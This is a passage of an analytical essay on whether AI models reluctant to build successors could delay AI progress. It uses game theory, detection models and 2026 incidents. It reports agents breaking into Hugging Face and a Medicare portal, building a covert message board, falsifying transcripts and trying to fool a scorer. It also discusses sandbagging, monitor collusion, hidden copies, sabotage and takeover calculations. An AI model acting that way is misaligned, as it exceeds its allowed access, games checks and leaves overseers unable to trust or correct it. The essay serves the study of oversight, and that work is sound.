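An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models matters because anyone with enough computing power can try to train the reluctance out of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw copies that others already have. A leading company whose own AI refused to help could also use an open-weight model instead.

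Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) made a similar comparison using a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the gap was 177 days. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gaps longer.

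Some tests show larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot easily prepare for. Part of the difference may arise because outside providers run the open models badly during private tests.

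The gap between countries partly overlaps with the gap between open and closed models. Many Chinese models are open-weight, but some are closed, and the open-weight Amazon Ergo is American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to about nine months, from the current three to six.

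If all closed models stopped doing AI research for 24 months while the developers of open-weight models continued, the delay would be roughly three to ten months, judging by these figures. It would be longer if those developers had too few chips to continue at the leaders' pace. A developer whose model matches the old leader on a test may still lack the computing power to run as many copies or experiments.

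### The chance that every AI holds back

A pause much longer than the gaps between companies delays the frontier by its full length only if every AI able to replace the leader also pauses. Suppose there are five such AIs and each would pause with probability 0.9. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five pause is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If they are fully correlated, so that either all five pause or none does, the chance is 0.9.

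| Number of AIs | Chance that all pause, independent choices | Chance that all pause, fully correlated choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

For five independent AIs to have a 90% chance of all pausing, each would have to pause with a probability of about 98%.

These chances have a large effect on the delay. If the five companies follow one another at two-month intervals, every pause lasts 24 months, and the AIs choose independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one AI goes ahead. In those cases, the frontier is delayed by at most eight months, and by about 3.6 months on average. Including the cases in which every AI pauses, the expected delay is 15.6 months. If the AIs' choices are fully correlated, the expected delay rises to 21.6 months, but there is a 10% chance that no AI pauses.

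Similar training could lead different companies' AIs to make similar choices. Companies train their models on much of the same human writing, which includes arguments about the danger of more capable AI, and they copy one another's methods. A model distilled from another may also acquire its attitudes along with its abilities. But each company also trains its models to have a particular character, and small differences in character could lead to different choices when the arguments for and against waiting are nearly balanced. No one has published a measurement of how strongly the choices of different companies' AIs would be correlated.

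### Selection against reluctance

Correlation can also work against a pause, because all the companies have a similar reason to remove reluctance. Besides retraining a model that refuses to help, a company can train several versions and keep the one that does the most useful research. If each version has an independent 90% chance of being reluctant, a company that trains ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one that is willing. In practice the versions would share most of their training, so a company might have to change its methods more to find a willing model.

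The same selection happens between companies. If four have reluctant AIs and a fifth does not, the fifth eventually takes the lead. Its AI then does the research that most affects the speed of an intelligence explosion, even though most AIs at that level are reluctant. The AI at the frontier is therefore less likely to pause than a typical AI at that level.

A model that quietly works below its ability is harder for a company to select against than one that refuses. If it falls far enough behind the alternatives, however, the company will replace it without learning why it underperformed. A company might choose to keep a model that argues for caution, but doing so would be a commercial risk unless its competitors did the same.

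### Conitzer's game

The problem of wanting to stop only if others do is familiar from game theory. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, November 2026) models it as a game between two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep designing better ones. People at an event the month before had disagreed about whether the situation was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by taking the selfish option whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither took it.

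In Conitzer's game, a player that starts self-improvement gains a benefit of 1. It also causes expected damage of r, which both players suffer equally. A player gains nothing from the other's self-improvement. The payoffs depend on whether the damage from two processes adds up:

| What happens | A player's payoff if risks add up | A player's payoff if risks do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
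| Only this player starts | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Only the other player starts | −r | −r |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

When the risks add together, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the other player does, so starting is better if r is below 1 and worse if r is above 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r. This is negative when r is above 1/2, so both would be better off if neither started. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

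Conitzer gives an example of each case. With r = 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2. With r = 3/4, both still start, but each loses 1/2 and would have preferred that neither had started. With r = 3/2, a player that starts alone loses 1/2 and the other loses 3/2. Neither has a reason to start, so they don't need an agreement.

The result for high risks changes if a second process adds no danger to the first. This would be true if, for instance, every such process would destroy humanity or none would, and nobody knew which. Once one player has started, the other gains the benefit of 1 by starting too. If r is above 1, there are then two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In one, neither player starts. In the other, both start, and each loses 1/2 if r = 3/2.

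Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other did not, but if one always does, the other gains no safety by sitting in the dark. He suggests the neighbours could end up in the bad equilibrium, where both light candles, out of habit. They might have lit small candles for years before only large ones were available. AI companies have similarly become used to one another's continual improvements.

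He thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions. Suppose a second process adds a fraction k of the damage done by the first. If the other player has started, starting as well changes a player's payoff by 1 − k × r. With r = 3/2, racing remains an equilibrium as long as the second process adds less than two thirds of the damage of the first. At that level of risk, whether racing is an equilibrium depends largely on whether the dangers of two self-improving AIs are separate or shared.

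### What changes when the players are AIs

The players in Conitzer's game are companies or countries. The game can be extended to AIs by letting r stand for the damage to each AI's own goals. An AI and its developer could then disagree about whether to start. If a successor served the developer well but did not share the AI's goals, r might be 1/4 for the company and 3/2 for the AI. If the AI's goals were very close to the company's, the two values would be nearly the same.

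If a rival AI with different goals builds a successor loyal to itself, the first AI may also end up with less than the zero payoff Conitzer assigns to this outcome. This does not change the first AI's best reply, because it suffers the loss whether or not it builds a successor too. But it makes a race worse for everyone. If a rival's success lowers an AI's payoff by 0.5 and risks add up, the Prisoner's Dilemma begins at r = 1/4 instead of 1/2.

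The risks that successors pose to an AI's goals may often not be additive. An AI that cares only about bending metal loses almost everything once any hostile successor controls the world's metal, so a second hostile successor would do little further harm. A successor the AI built itself would have at least some chance of sharing its goals. A rival's decision to build therefore raises the AI's replacement risk and, with it, the pressure to gamble on its own successor. In the earlier example, an AI with present prospects worth 1 would build only if its chance of success was above 20%. If a rival's decision to build cut those prospects to 0.2, a chance above 4% would be enough, provided that the AI's successor could still compete with the rival's.

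A commenter in the forum debate about AI refusal makes this point without the mathematics, arguing that an AI may decide refusing is futile because another company's AI will build a successor anyway, just as companies reason about their competitors. Another commenter expects more capable AIs to be better at coordinating and at judging the danger.

In the version where risks do not add up, with r = 3/2, an AI that starts loses 1/2 whatever its rival does. An AI that holds back loses nothing if the rival also holds back, and 3/2 if the rival starts. The AI should therefore hold back only if it trusts the rival enough to think the chance of the rival starting is below one third.

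A single rival that is 90% likely to hold back meets this condition easily. Four such rivals choosing independently do not, because the chance that at least one of them starts is 34%. The AI would then do slightly better by starting, and if the others reasoned the same way, all five would go ahead even though each would prefer that nobody did. If the rivals' choices were fully correlated, the chance that any of them starts would be only 10%, and the AI would hold back. Correlation would therefore make it more likely that reluctant AIs all wait, and also give each of them a better reason to wait.

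Real AIs also face a less clear choice than Conitzer's players do. He describes starting self-improvement as pressing a button, but calls this a simplification and says people could make the decision clearer by defining a red line. An AI that fixes code and analyses experiments may never reach an obvious point at which it starts building a successor. Without a red line, rival AIs would struggle to specify what they had agreed not to do, or to notice when one of them had done it.

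### Whether AIs could coordinate better than people

Salib expects AIs to coordinate more easily than humans do. In 2024 he had suggested that AI development may have two equilibria, one in which everyone builds AI to defend against everyone else's and one in which nobody builds it. AIs might be able to reach the second because there would be few of them, they could show each other their code, and exact copies could predict each other's actions.

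One argument is that the first AI able to improve itself would be alone and could hold back without anyone else's agreement, whereas human restraint would require agreement among the several dozen laboratories that Salib estimated could make new breakthroughs in machine learning. Judging by the gaps between the leading companies, the AI might be alone for only a few weeks or months, and its restraint would not stop people at the other companies from building a second such AI. Salib concedes that even if the first three, five or seven AIs agreed to hold back, humans would probably keep making more, and the agreement could break down as the number of AIs grew. He suggests that the AIs might then obstruct human research as well, which would take far more power than declining to help.

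Research on *program games* gives some support to the argument from visible code. In these games, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they choose. The simplest way for two programs to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma is for each to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls this arrangement brittle, because both players have to submit the same program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant comment added to the code would prevent cooperation. AIs from different companies would differ much more than that, so they could not cooperate this way.

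*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes programs that can cooperate without being identical. Each one cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. These programs never cooperate with an opponent that defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explores another approach, in which players cooperate when they are sufficiently alike. This may better describe AIs with similar training.

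Real AIs would usually know much less about each other than these programs do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies programs that have only partial information about their opponent. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency let the programs sustain more cooperation, and it also led to more cooperation in a simulation where successful strategies became more common. These results support Salib's general idea, but the players were formal programs that could prove things about each other, and nobody can prove how a language model with billions of parameters will behave.

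Salib acknowledges only in a footnote that an AI might find another's code hard to interpret, but this is a serious problem for his argument. The AI pauses because it can't tell what goals a trained system has, so it also can't tell from a rival's parameters whether the rival will hold back. If it could read them that well, it would be much closer to checking its own successors, and might soon have no need to pause. AIs would therefore be least able to verify each other's intentions during the period when a pause depends on it. They could still learn something from each other's behaviour, as people do, but then they would lose the special advantage over people that Salib claims for them.

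Developers could also prevent the exchange, since they guard their models' parameters as trade secrets and decide which other systems a model can communicate with. Duclaux and colleagues recommend attending to how much AIs can learn about one another, because transparency that helps AIs cooperate could also help them collude against their overseers. Even a promise that an AI could verify might not last, because a company can later retrain its AI, whereas a program in these games stays the same after the players have read it.

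Copies of one model have a better chance of acting together. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI agents worked together to trick an evaluation in the incidents involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which seemed individually irrational. This is evidence that AIs can cooperate to their own disadvantage, but the agents were working for the same company and towards a shared goal. It is weak evidence on whether AIs at competing companies would hold back for each other's sake. Cooperation among copies would make the refusal within one company more complete, but its competitors would still be only weeks or months behind.

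## Whether a longer pause gives humans more chance to detect misalignment

Even a pause that rivals cut short after a few months could be valuable if people used it to discover that an AI was misaligned. Its value depends on how easily people can see signs of misalignment and on what the AI does during the pause.

### When oversight is possible

The *oversight window* is the period when AIs are capable enough to show dangerous misalignment and humans can still detect and correct it. It opens once AIs can do things that would reveal a dangerous goal, such as breaking into a computer or deceiving the person who set the task. A weaker AI may already have such a goal, but people can learn little about it from the AI's behavior. The window closes, at the latest, when AIs reach the *takeover level*, the capability at which they could take power from humans and keep it.

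A pause lengthens the window only if it happens while the window is open. The *pause level* is the capability at which the AIs stop improving. If this level is too low for dangerous goals to show, the pause delays the window without lengthening it. If it is above the takeover level, the window has already closed. This section assumes for now that the AIs stop between these two levels and that no rival overtakes them.

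The window may still grow by less than the pause, because chips that accumulate during the pause can make the later takeoff faster. Suppose that half of the takeoff falls inside the window. Without a pause, a 12-month takeoff would give a window of six months. If a two-year pause shortened the takeoff to two months, the window would be the 24 months of the pause plus one month of takeoff, which is 19 months longer than without the pause.

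Within the window, people must notice a sign of possible misalignment, interpret it and act on it. According to the National Law Review, most frameworks for governing AI assume that a human can "observe, evaluate and intervene", which are nearly the same steps. Noticing may require only an alarm or a strange result. Interpreting the sign means deciding whether it reflects a software fault, a single act of cheating or a lasting goal. Acting could mean switching the system off, retraining it or keeping it away from work on the next model.

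In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, proposes measuring the time engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be, which covers the first two steps. He warns that engineers become "rubber stamps" if they can't check the work of AI agents in time. A pause alone would not solve this, because AIs that have stopped becoming more capable could still produce work faster than people can review it.

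### How much detection extra time buys

A simple model shows how the length of the window could affect the chance of detection. Suppose that people are equally likely to discover the misalignment in every month that they have not yet done so, and that discovery takes m months on average. The chance that they discover it within T months is then

1 − e^(−T/m).

If the mean time to detection, m, is six months, extending the window from three months to nine raises the chance of detection from 39% to 78%. But some misaligned AIs may never show a sign that people can use to detect misalignment. If 40% never do, the chances fall to 24% and 47%.

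| Average time to detection (m) | Three-month window | Nine-month window | Three months, if 40% of cases never show a usable sign | Nine months, if 40% never do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 78% | 99% | 47% | 59% |
| 6 months | 39% | 78% | 24% | 47% |
| 36 months | 8% | 22% | 5% | 13% |

The extra six months help most in the middle row. If misalignment is easy to find, people will probably find it in the shorter window, and if it is very hard to find, nine months are too few. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured m for hidden goals.

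The table counts a discovery on the last day as a success, although people would then have no time to respond. Suppose that interpreting a sign and acting on it take two months. People must then notice the sign within the first month of a three-month window or the first seven months of a nine-month window. With m at six months and a usable sign in every case, their chances of noticing it in time are 15% and 69%. The longer window makes success more than four times as likely, compared with twice as likely when the response takes no time.

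Failing to find misalignment during a pause is also evidence that the AI is aligned, though possibly weak evidence. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that an AI is misaligned, and that an aligned AI never causes a false alarm. If every misaligned AI is detectable, with a mean detection time m of six months, nine months without a discovery lower the probability of misalignment to 18%. If 40% of misaligned AIs never show a usable sign, the probability falls only to 35%, and further waiting can never bring it below 29%.

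### How long detection took in 2026

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to 8 May, when an agent in training received a task that it could not complete without the internet. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. It failed, but found that it could leave files there. Other agents soon used such files as a message board, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

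A security alarm went off on 27 June. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had internet access again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

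Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It ended the attack two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July it disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI got in touch the next day to ask whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. OpenAI (2026) announced its role the following day.

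The second case is a breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

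| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Public disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | 26 June to 4 July | Alarm on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | 5 August, in a conference talk | Server offline on 5 July, tests resumed on 7 July |
| Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July, with the break-in from 11 July | Alarm on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Test blocked by 20 July, all training and use of the main model stopped on 25 July |
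| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Agency told on 10 September, its checks began on 11 September, government review and forensic investigation announced on 24 September |

After the first internal sighting in May, OpenAI took 55 days to understand, on 20 July, that its agents had attacked another company, and another five days to stop all work with the main model involved. Most of the delay was therefore in working out what the sightings meant. Different employees had seen the message board, the forbidden internet access and the network scans, but as late as 6 July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test.

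In the Medicare case, the breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, the agency was told 29 days later, and the public found out two weeks after that. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian government systems also failed to detect the breach. Disclosure can take even longer when a company doesn't volunteer it. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters revealed it, although some employees had known for weeks. A government or another company can't respond to misalignment until someone tells them about it.

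Both cases suggest a delay of about two months before the developer understood what had happened, which is the top row of the detection table. That row is probably too optimistic for an AI with hidden goals. The agents attacked other organisations' computers and one of the victims noticed, but a goal that an AI has not yet acted on has no victims who could notice it. The known incidents also exclude any that nobody has discovered yet, so the average delay for all incidents must be longer than the average for these.

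Extra time can reveal problems that people missed when they happened, as long as they have kept the records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack and discovered the Medicare breach during that review. One discovery can therefore show people what to look for elsewhere.

### How long it takes to interpret a sign

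Outside investigators had unusually good evidence about the Hugging Face attack, including the agents' written reasoning, but still found it hard to interpret. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

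The investigators first thought the name of the agent that coordinated much of this work was the name of a project phase, and they discovered their mistake only on their third visit. They also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test, but METR found that they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

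If agents are stealing answers, a company can hide the answers better, but if they are trying to corrupt the process that judges them, the company has to ask which of its other test results it can still trust. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation, including tracing such behaviour to its causes in training, could take weeks or months. A three-month window leaves little time for that, but nine months might be enough even if the first explanation turned out to be wrong.

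### Concealment and AI monitors

The detection model assumes that the AI is as easy to catch in the ninth month as in the first, but an AI that spent the pause studying its overseers might become harder to catch. If m doubled from 6 to 12 months after the first three months, the chance of detection within nine months would be 63% instead of 78%. If the AI became undetectable after three months, the chance would stay at 39% however long the pause lasted.

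The agents in the Hugging Face attack were already trying to conceal their actions. They researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and some found a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. METR found falsified passages, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which did not make the check they feared, but human investigators relied on the same transcripts. On 19 July, agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

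OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" in their written reasoning about their attempts to deceive. This helps investigators a great deal, but they could lose that advantage, because a model that expected people to read its reasoning might leave its plans out.

But a pause can also make misalignment easier to detect, because researchers can improve their methods while the model stays the same. In an uninterrupted takeoff, they would soon have to examine a more capable model. If better methods halved m from six months to three after the first three months, the chance of detection within nine months would rise to 92%. Whether extra time is worth more or less than in the simple model therefore depends on whether the monitors or the AI learn faster.

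Many of the monitors will themselves be AIs, because there is too much activity for people to read. The METR and Redwood investigators had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Monitors that share the goals of the AI they are watching could stay silent every time, whereas unreliable monitors miss things at random. Suppose that AI monitors would normally make 80% of the discoveries and people the rest. If the AI monitors kept quiet, m would rise from six months to 30, and the chance of detection within nine months would fall from 78% to 26%. Even a three-month window would give a better chance of detection than that if the monitors did not collude.

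The evidence on AI monitors is mixed. The National Law Review points out that none of the agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted a researcher, even though they knew they should not cheat. But when OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its public products, which it had not used during the test, on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. The agents were all trying to pass the same test, whereas the reviewer had a separate job. Developers would therefore have reason to choose monitors that gain nothing from the success of the AI they monitor, such as older models that might not cooperate with it.

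### Whether the pause is itself a sign

When a model openly refuses to help build its successor, its developers can investigate the refusal. One prediction from the forum debate is that nearly every laboratory would eventually receive dire warnings from its own models, and that some models would try to stop training runs. If models from several companies behaved this way, their developers could hardly attribute the behavior to a fault in one company's training.

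Refusing to build a successor would not prove that a model was misaligned, however, because a model that shared human goals would also have reason to fear a successor that did not. How a model holds back may be more informative than whether it does. An aligned model has little reason to hide its concern from the people it is trying to protect. A misaligned model might also object openly, citing human safety because that argument is the most likely to persuade. But a model that deliberately underperforms while claiming to do its best is deceiving its developers, which is a sign of misalignment whatever its motive.

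Quiet underperformance is also much harder to see. AI research may slow down because good ideas are becoming harder to find or because experiments are waiting for chips. A laboratory whose progress fell by a third could easily blame either. Several measurements could help to tell these explanations apart:

- Researchers could give the model pairs of equally difficult tasks, one described as work on its successor and the other as work on, say, a weather model. Diminishing returns would affect both, while reluctance should affect only the first.
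- They could give the successor work to an older model or to people. If an older model that is worse at everything else does equally well on this work, the newer one may be holding back.
- They could briefly train the model on good examples of the work. A sudden jump, larger than the examples could plausibly have taught, would suggest that the model had the ability all along.
- They could set it research problems that the company had already solved but never published, so that they knew what a good answer looked like.

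The first of these needs a fairly large sample. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of the ordinary tasks and 60% of the matching successor tasks. A gap that large would arise by chance in about one in 500 comparisons with 100 tasks of each kind, but in about one in six with 20 of each. Laboratories can easily collect hundreds of programming tasks, but they make only a few major decisions a year about which line of research to follow. An AI that gave bad advice on those decisions alone could cause a long delay, and there would be too few cases to detect the pattern statistically.

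The timing of a slowdown may also help show whether reluctance caused it. Ideas should become harder to find gradually and for every company, whereas reluctance could appear abruptly with a particular model. A slowdown caused by a chip shortage should ease when more chips arrive. None of these signs is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test and try harder, or underperform on all machine learning tasks so that no gap appears. Underperforming on all of them would make the model look weak and more likely to be replaced.

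Developers would also have to take these measurements before they train reluctance out of the model. Training might stop the model from refusing without changing the goal that made it refuse. The pause would then end, and developers would lose a sign of possible misalignment.

### What people could do with the time

People could use the pause to solve alignment as well as to look for misalignment. Salib thinks humans would have a "fighting chance" to solve alignment first, because the AIs would have stopped at about human ability. Humans could then align the existing AIs to human goals, and those AIs would build only successors that shared those goals.

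A longer pause does not necessarily improve this chance. If the pause ends when the AIs solve alignment, it will be long because the problem is hard, and the same difficulty will slow people down. Suppose that people would take a months on average to solve alignment and the AIs b months, with a constant chance of success each month. People then finish first with probability

b/(a + b).

If people take as long on average to detect misalignment as the AIs take to solve the problem, people have a 50% chance of detecting it first, whether that average is one year or ten. If people need 60 months on average and the AIs need 20, the chance is 25%.

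Detection improves these odds because people don't have to solve alignment to stop using an AI that they know is misaligned. If detection takes six months on average in the last example, and people act as soon as they detect the problem, the chance that they either detect the misalignment or solve alignment before the AIs finish rises from 25% to 79%. That chance falls to 57% if 40% of misaligned AIs never show a usable sign. On these numbers, a laboratory would gain more from looking for misalignment than from racing the AIs to a solution, although the two kinds of research overlap.

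Salib warns that people could waste the opportunity by building superhuman AIs without help from reluctant AIs. The superhuman AIs would probably solve alignment before people did, then build successors that served the AIs' own goals. He adds that running millions of human-level AIs and letting them coordinate freely could have the same effect, even without a new model.

The Hugging Face attack gives some support to this second warning. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. There were only about 1,200 agents, not millions, and they were cheating on a test, but they coordinated through an improvised message board that nobody had intended them to have. A company whose models had stopped improving would be tempted to run more copies and give them better ways to work together, which could shorten the oversight window even without better models.

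OpenAI's response to the attack shows more useful ways to spend the time. Its plans include closer monitoring of its models' reasoning, tests for misalignment throughout training, and rules about which signs staff must escalate and who may stop a run. These measures address the failures of interpretation in May and June. Even so, Cybernews reports that in September an agent again reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and that OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. In June its staff had let a test continue after a warning, so by September the company had at least become more willing to act.

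### What the AI could do with the time

An AI can also prepare during a pause. Besides working on successor alignment, it could hide copies of itself, collect passwords or make itself so useful that people become reluctant to switch it off. Some preparations can outlast the AI that makes them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left in the package server by the earlier attacks, and used them to regain administrator control. The earlier agents may not have left these deliberately, but an AI that planned ahead could do so.

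If the AIs obstructed human research, as Salib suggests they might, they could corrupt data, insert bugs, damage hardware or mislead researchers with false results. In principle, this would lengthen the pause and give people more time to detect misalignment. But the same false results could also mislead researchers trying to understand the AI, because alignment and capabilities research often use the same models and code.

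Almost all of this activity gives people a chance to catch the AI. A hidden copy needs a computer to run on, and sabotage leaves faulty code that someone may trace. An AI that does nothing suspicious is the hardest to catch, but it gains the least from waiting. A misaligned AI therefore has to choose between preparing and staying hidden. People can make that choice harder by searching thoroughly enough that even modest preparations are risky.

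### A shared interest in preventing the successor

Humans and a misaligned AI may both want to avoid building a more capable system as long as neither can align it. Some participants in forum debate therefore argue that such an AI is a potential ally, whatever its goals. The alliance would benefit humans because they would have a better chance in a conflict with the present AI alone than with both it and its successor.

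How far this common interest extends depends on whose goals the successor would share:

| Successor shares the goals of | What the AI would prefer | What humans would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Prevent it | Prevent it |
| The AI only | Build it | Prevent it |
| Humans only | Prevent it | Build it |
| Both | Build it | Build it |

The alliance holds in the first row, but a breakthrough on either side could end it. If the AI learned to align a successor to itself, it would want to build one. According to the forum argument, even this could have a benefit, because humans might be able to take the AI's alignment method and use it. But they would have to discover the method before the AI used it, and the AI would have a strong reason to hide it.

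The AI would have a second reason to object to a successor that humans do not share, because it would risk being replaced. If humans solved alignment first, the AI would therefore oppose the successor they most wanted. It might support a ban on successors and still obstruct the alignment research that would make a successor safe for people.

A misaligned AI could share humans' interest in a pause and still want to avoid oversight. If people discovered its goals, they would probably retrain it or shut it down, so it would benefit from a pause in which nobody examined it closely. Developers could try to change this by promising to preserve the weights of any model that admitted to being misaligned. The AI would have to believe the promise, and developers would have to accept that some models might falsely admit to misalignment to avoid deletion.

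The forum argument also includes a proposal for bringing out reluctance while people can still respond to it. Developers could add training text that makes it acceptable for an AI to ask its creators to stop. If AIs are going to resist their successors anyway, it would be better for them to do so early and honestly than later and by sabotage. However, a model trained on such text might ask people to stop because it had learned to repeat the request, which would make it harder to tell whether a warning was real.

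## A plateau in which misaligned AI holds power without improving

A pause gives people time only if the AIs stop before they are able to take power. Salib predicts that progress will level off early, once AIs can do every cognitive task about as well as an average human, "at least if AIs have their way". He adapts this threshold from a definition by Tom Davidson that refers to human professionals, but sets it lower because an average human can already recognise the danger.

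A *plateau* is a lasting period in which AI capability stays roughly level because the AIs prevent further improvement. Salib thinks it would be good news, since humans would face AIs about as capable as themselves. But he thinks these AIs might still hack computers, deceive people or control weapons, and he compares the possible damage to a nuclear war or a pandemic. Humanity could probably recover from many such disasters, but it might never recover from losing power to AIs that were able to keep it.

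### Why the AIs might stop too late

Salib's good news depends on the pause level being below the takeover level.

| Where the AIs stop | Could they take power? | Effect of their reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the takeover level | No | People gain time to detect misalignment |
| Just below it | Not yet, but more copies or wider access might be enough | People gain time, but the danger grows while they use it |
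| Above it | Yes | No stronger AI appears, but the existing AIs can take control |

The argument for reluctance gives no reason to expect the case in the first row. An AI holds back because it understands its own position and is good enough at machine learning research to have a choice about building a successor. Its ability to take power depends on other skills, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and organising large projects, and on how much of the economy people have already handed over to AI.

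The takeover level can also fall as computing power grows, even if the AIs don't improve. Suppose AIs of a certain ability could take power if ten million copies were running, but there are only enough chips for one million. If computing power kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, there would be enough for ten million after about 23 months. A two-year pause that began safely would then end with the AIs above the takeover level.

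Salib suggests that reluctant AIs might sabotage human research, which gives some reason to think the two levels could be close together. He presents such sabotage as a possible benefit, because it might prevent humans from destroying themselves with superintelligence when they had failed to coordinate. But AIs that could sabotage every advanced laboratory in the world, and keep doing it after people noticed, would already have taken one important decision away from humans, and they might need little more ability to take the rest.

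### How reluctance could lead to a takeover

A misaligned AI above the takeover level could bring about a plateau in four steps:

1. The AI cannot make a successor share its goals, so it does not try to become more capable.
2. It expects its developers to replace it or a rival to overtake it, so staying as it is would not be safe either.
3. It takes power with the abilities it already has.
4. It stops people and other AIs from building anything stronger, because a stronger system would threaten it whoever built it.

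The earlier comparison between waiting and building had only two options. An AI with a 40% chance of aligning a successor immediately (p), a 60% chance if it waited (q) and a replacement risk (h) of 40% did slightly better by building. Taking power is a third option. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and g the value to the AI of being in control with nobody able to replace it. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the AI should try when

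s × g > the larger of p and (1 − h) × q.

Suppose g is 0.9, because an AI in control would have plenty of time to solve successor alignment but might still fail. With a replacement risk of 40%, the AI should try to take power if its chance of success is above 44%. That threshold rises to 53% if the replacement risk is 20%, and to 67% if there is no risk. A company that keeps its old models running therefore gives them less reason to rebel, as well as less reason to gamble on a successor.

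Some AIs would have no use for power. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that an AI has reason to seek power only if it cares about the consequences of its actions over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and advance its goals. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. But an AI that refuses to build a successor because of what the successor would do later already cares about consequences further in the future. AIs that pause for Salib's reason are therefore more likely than AIs in general to have goals that power would serve.

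### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a fictional account of an AI that takes this route. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable and releases it to corporate customers. Sable steals a copy of its own weights and acquires 2,000 *GPUs*, the chips that AI models run on. It then tries to improve itself but discovers that more training would change its goals and that it is not intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand while preserving them.

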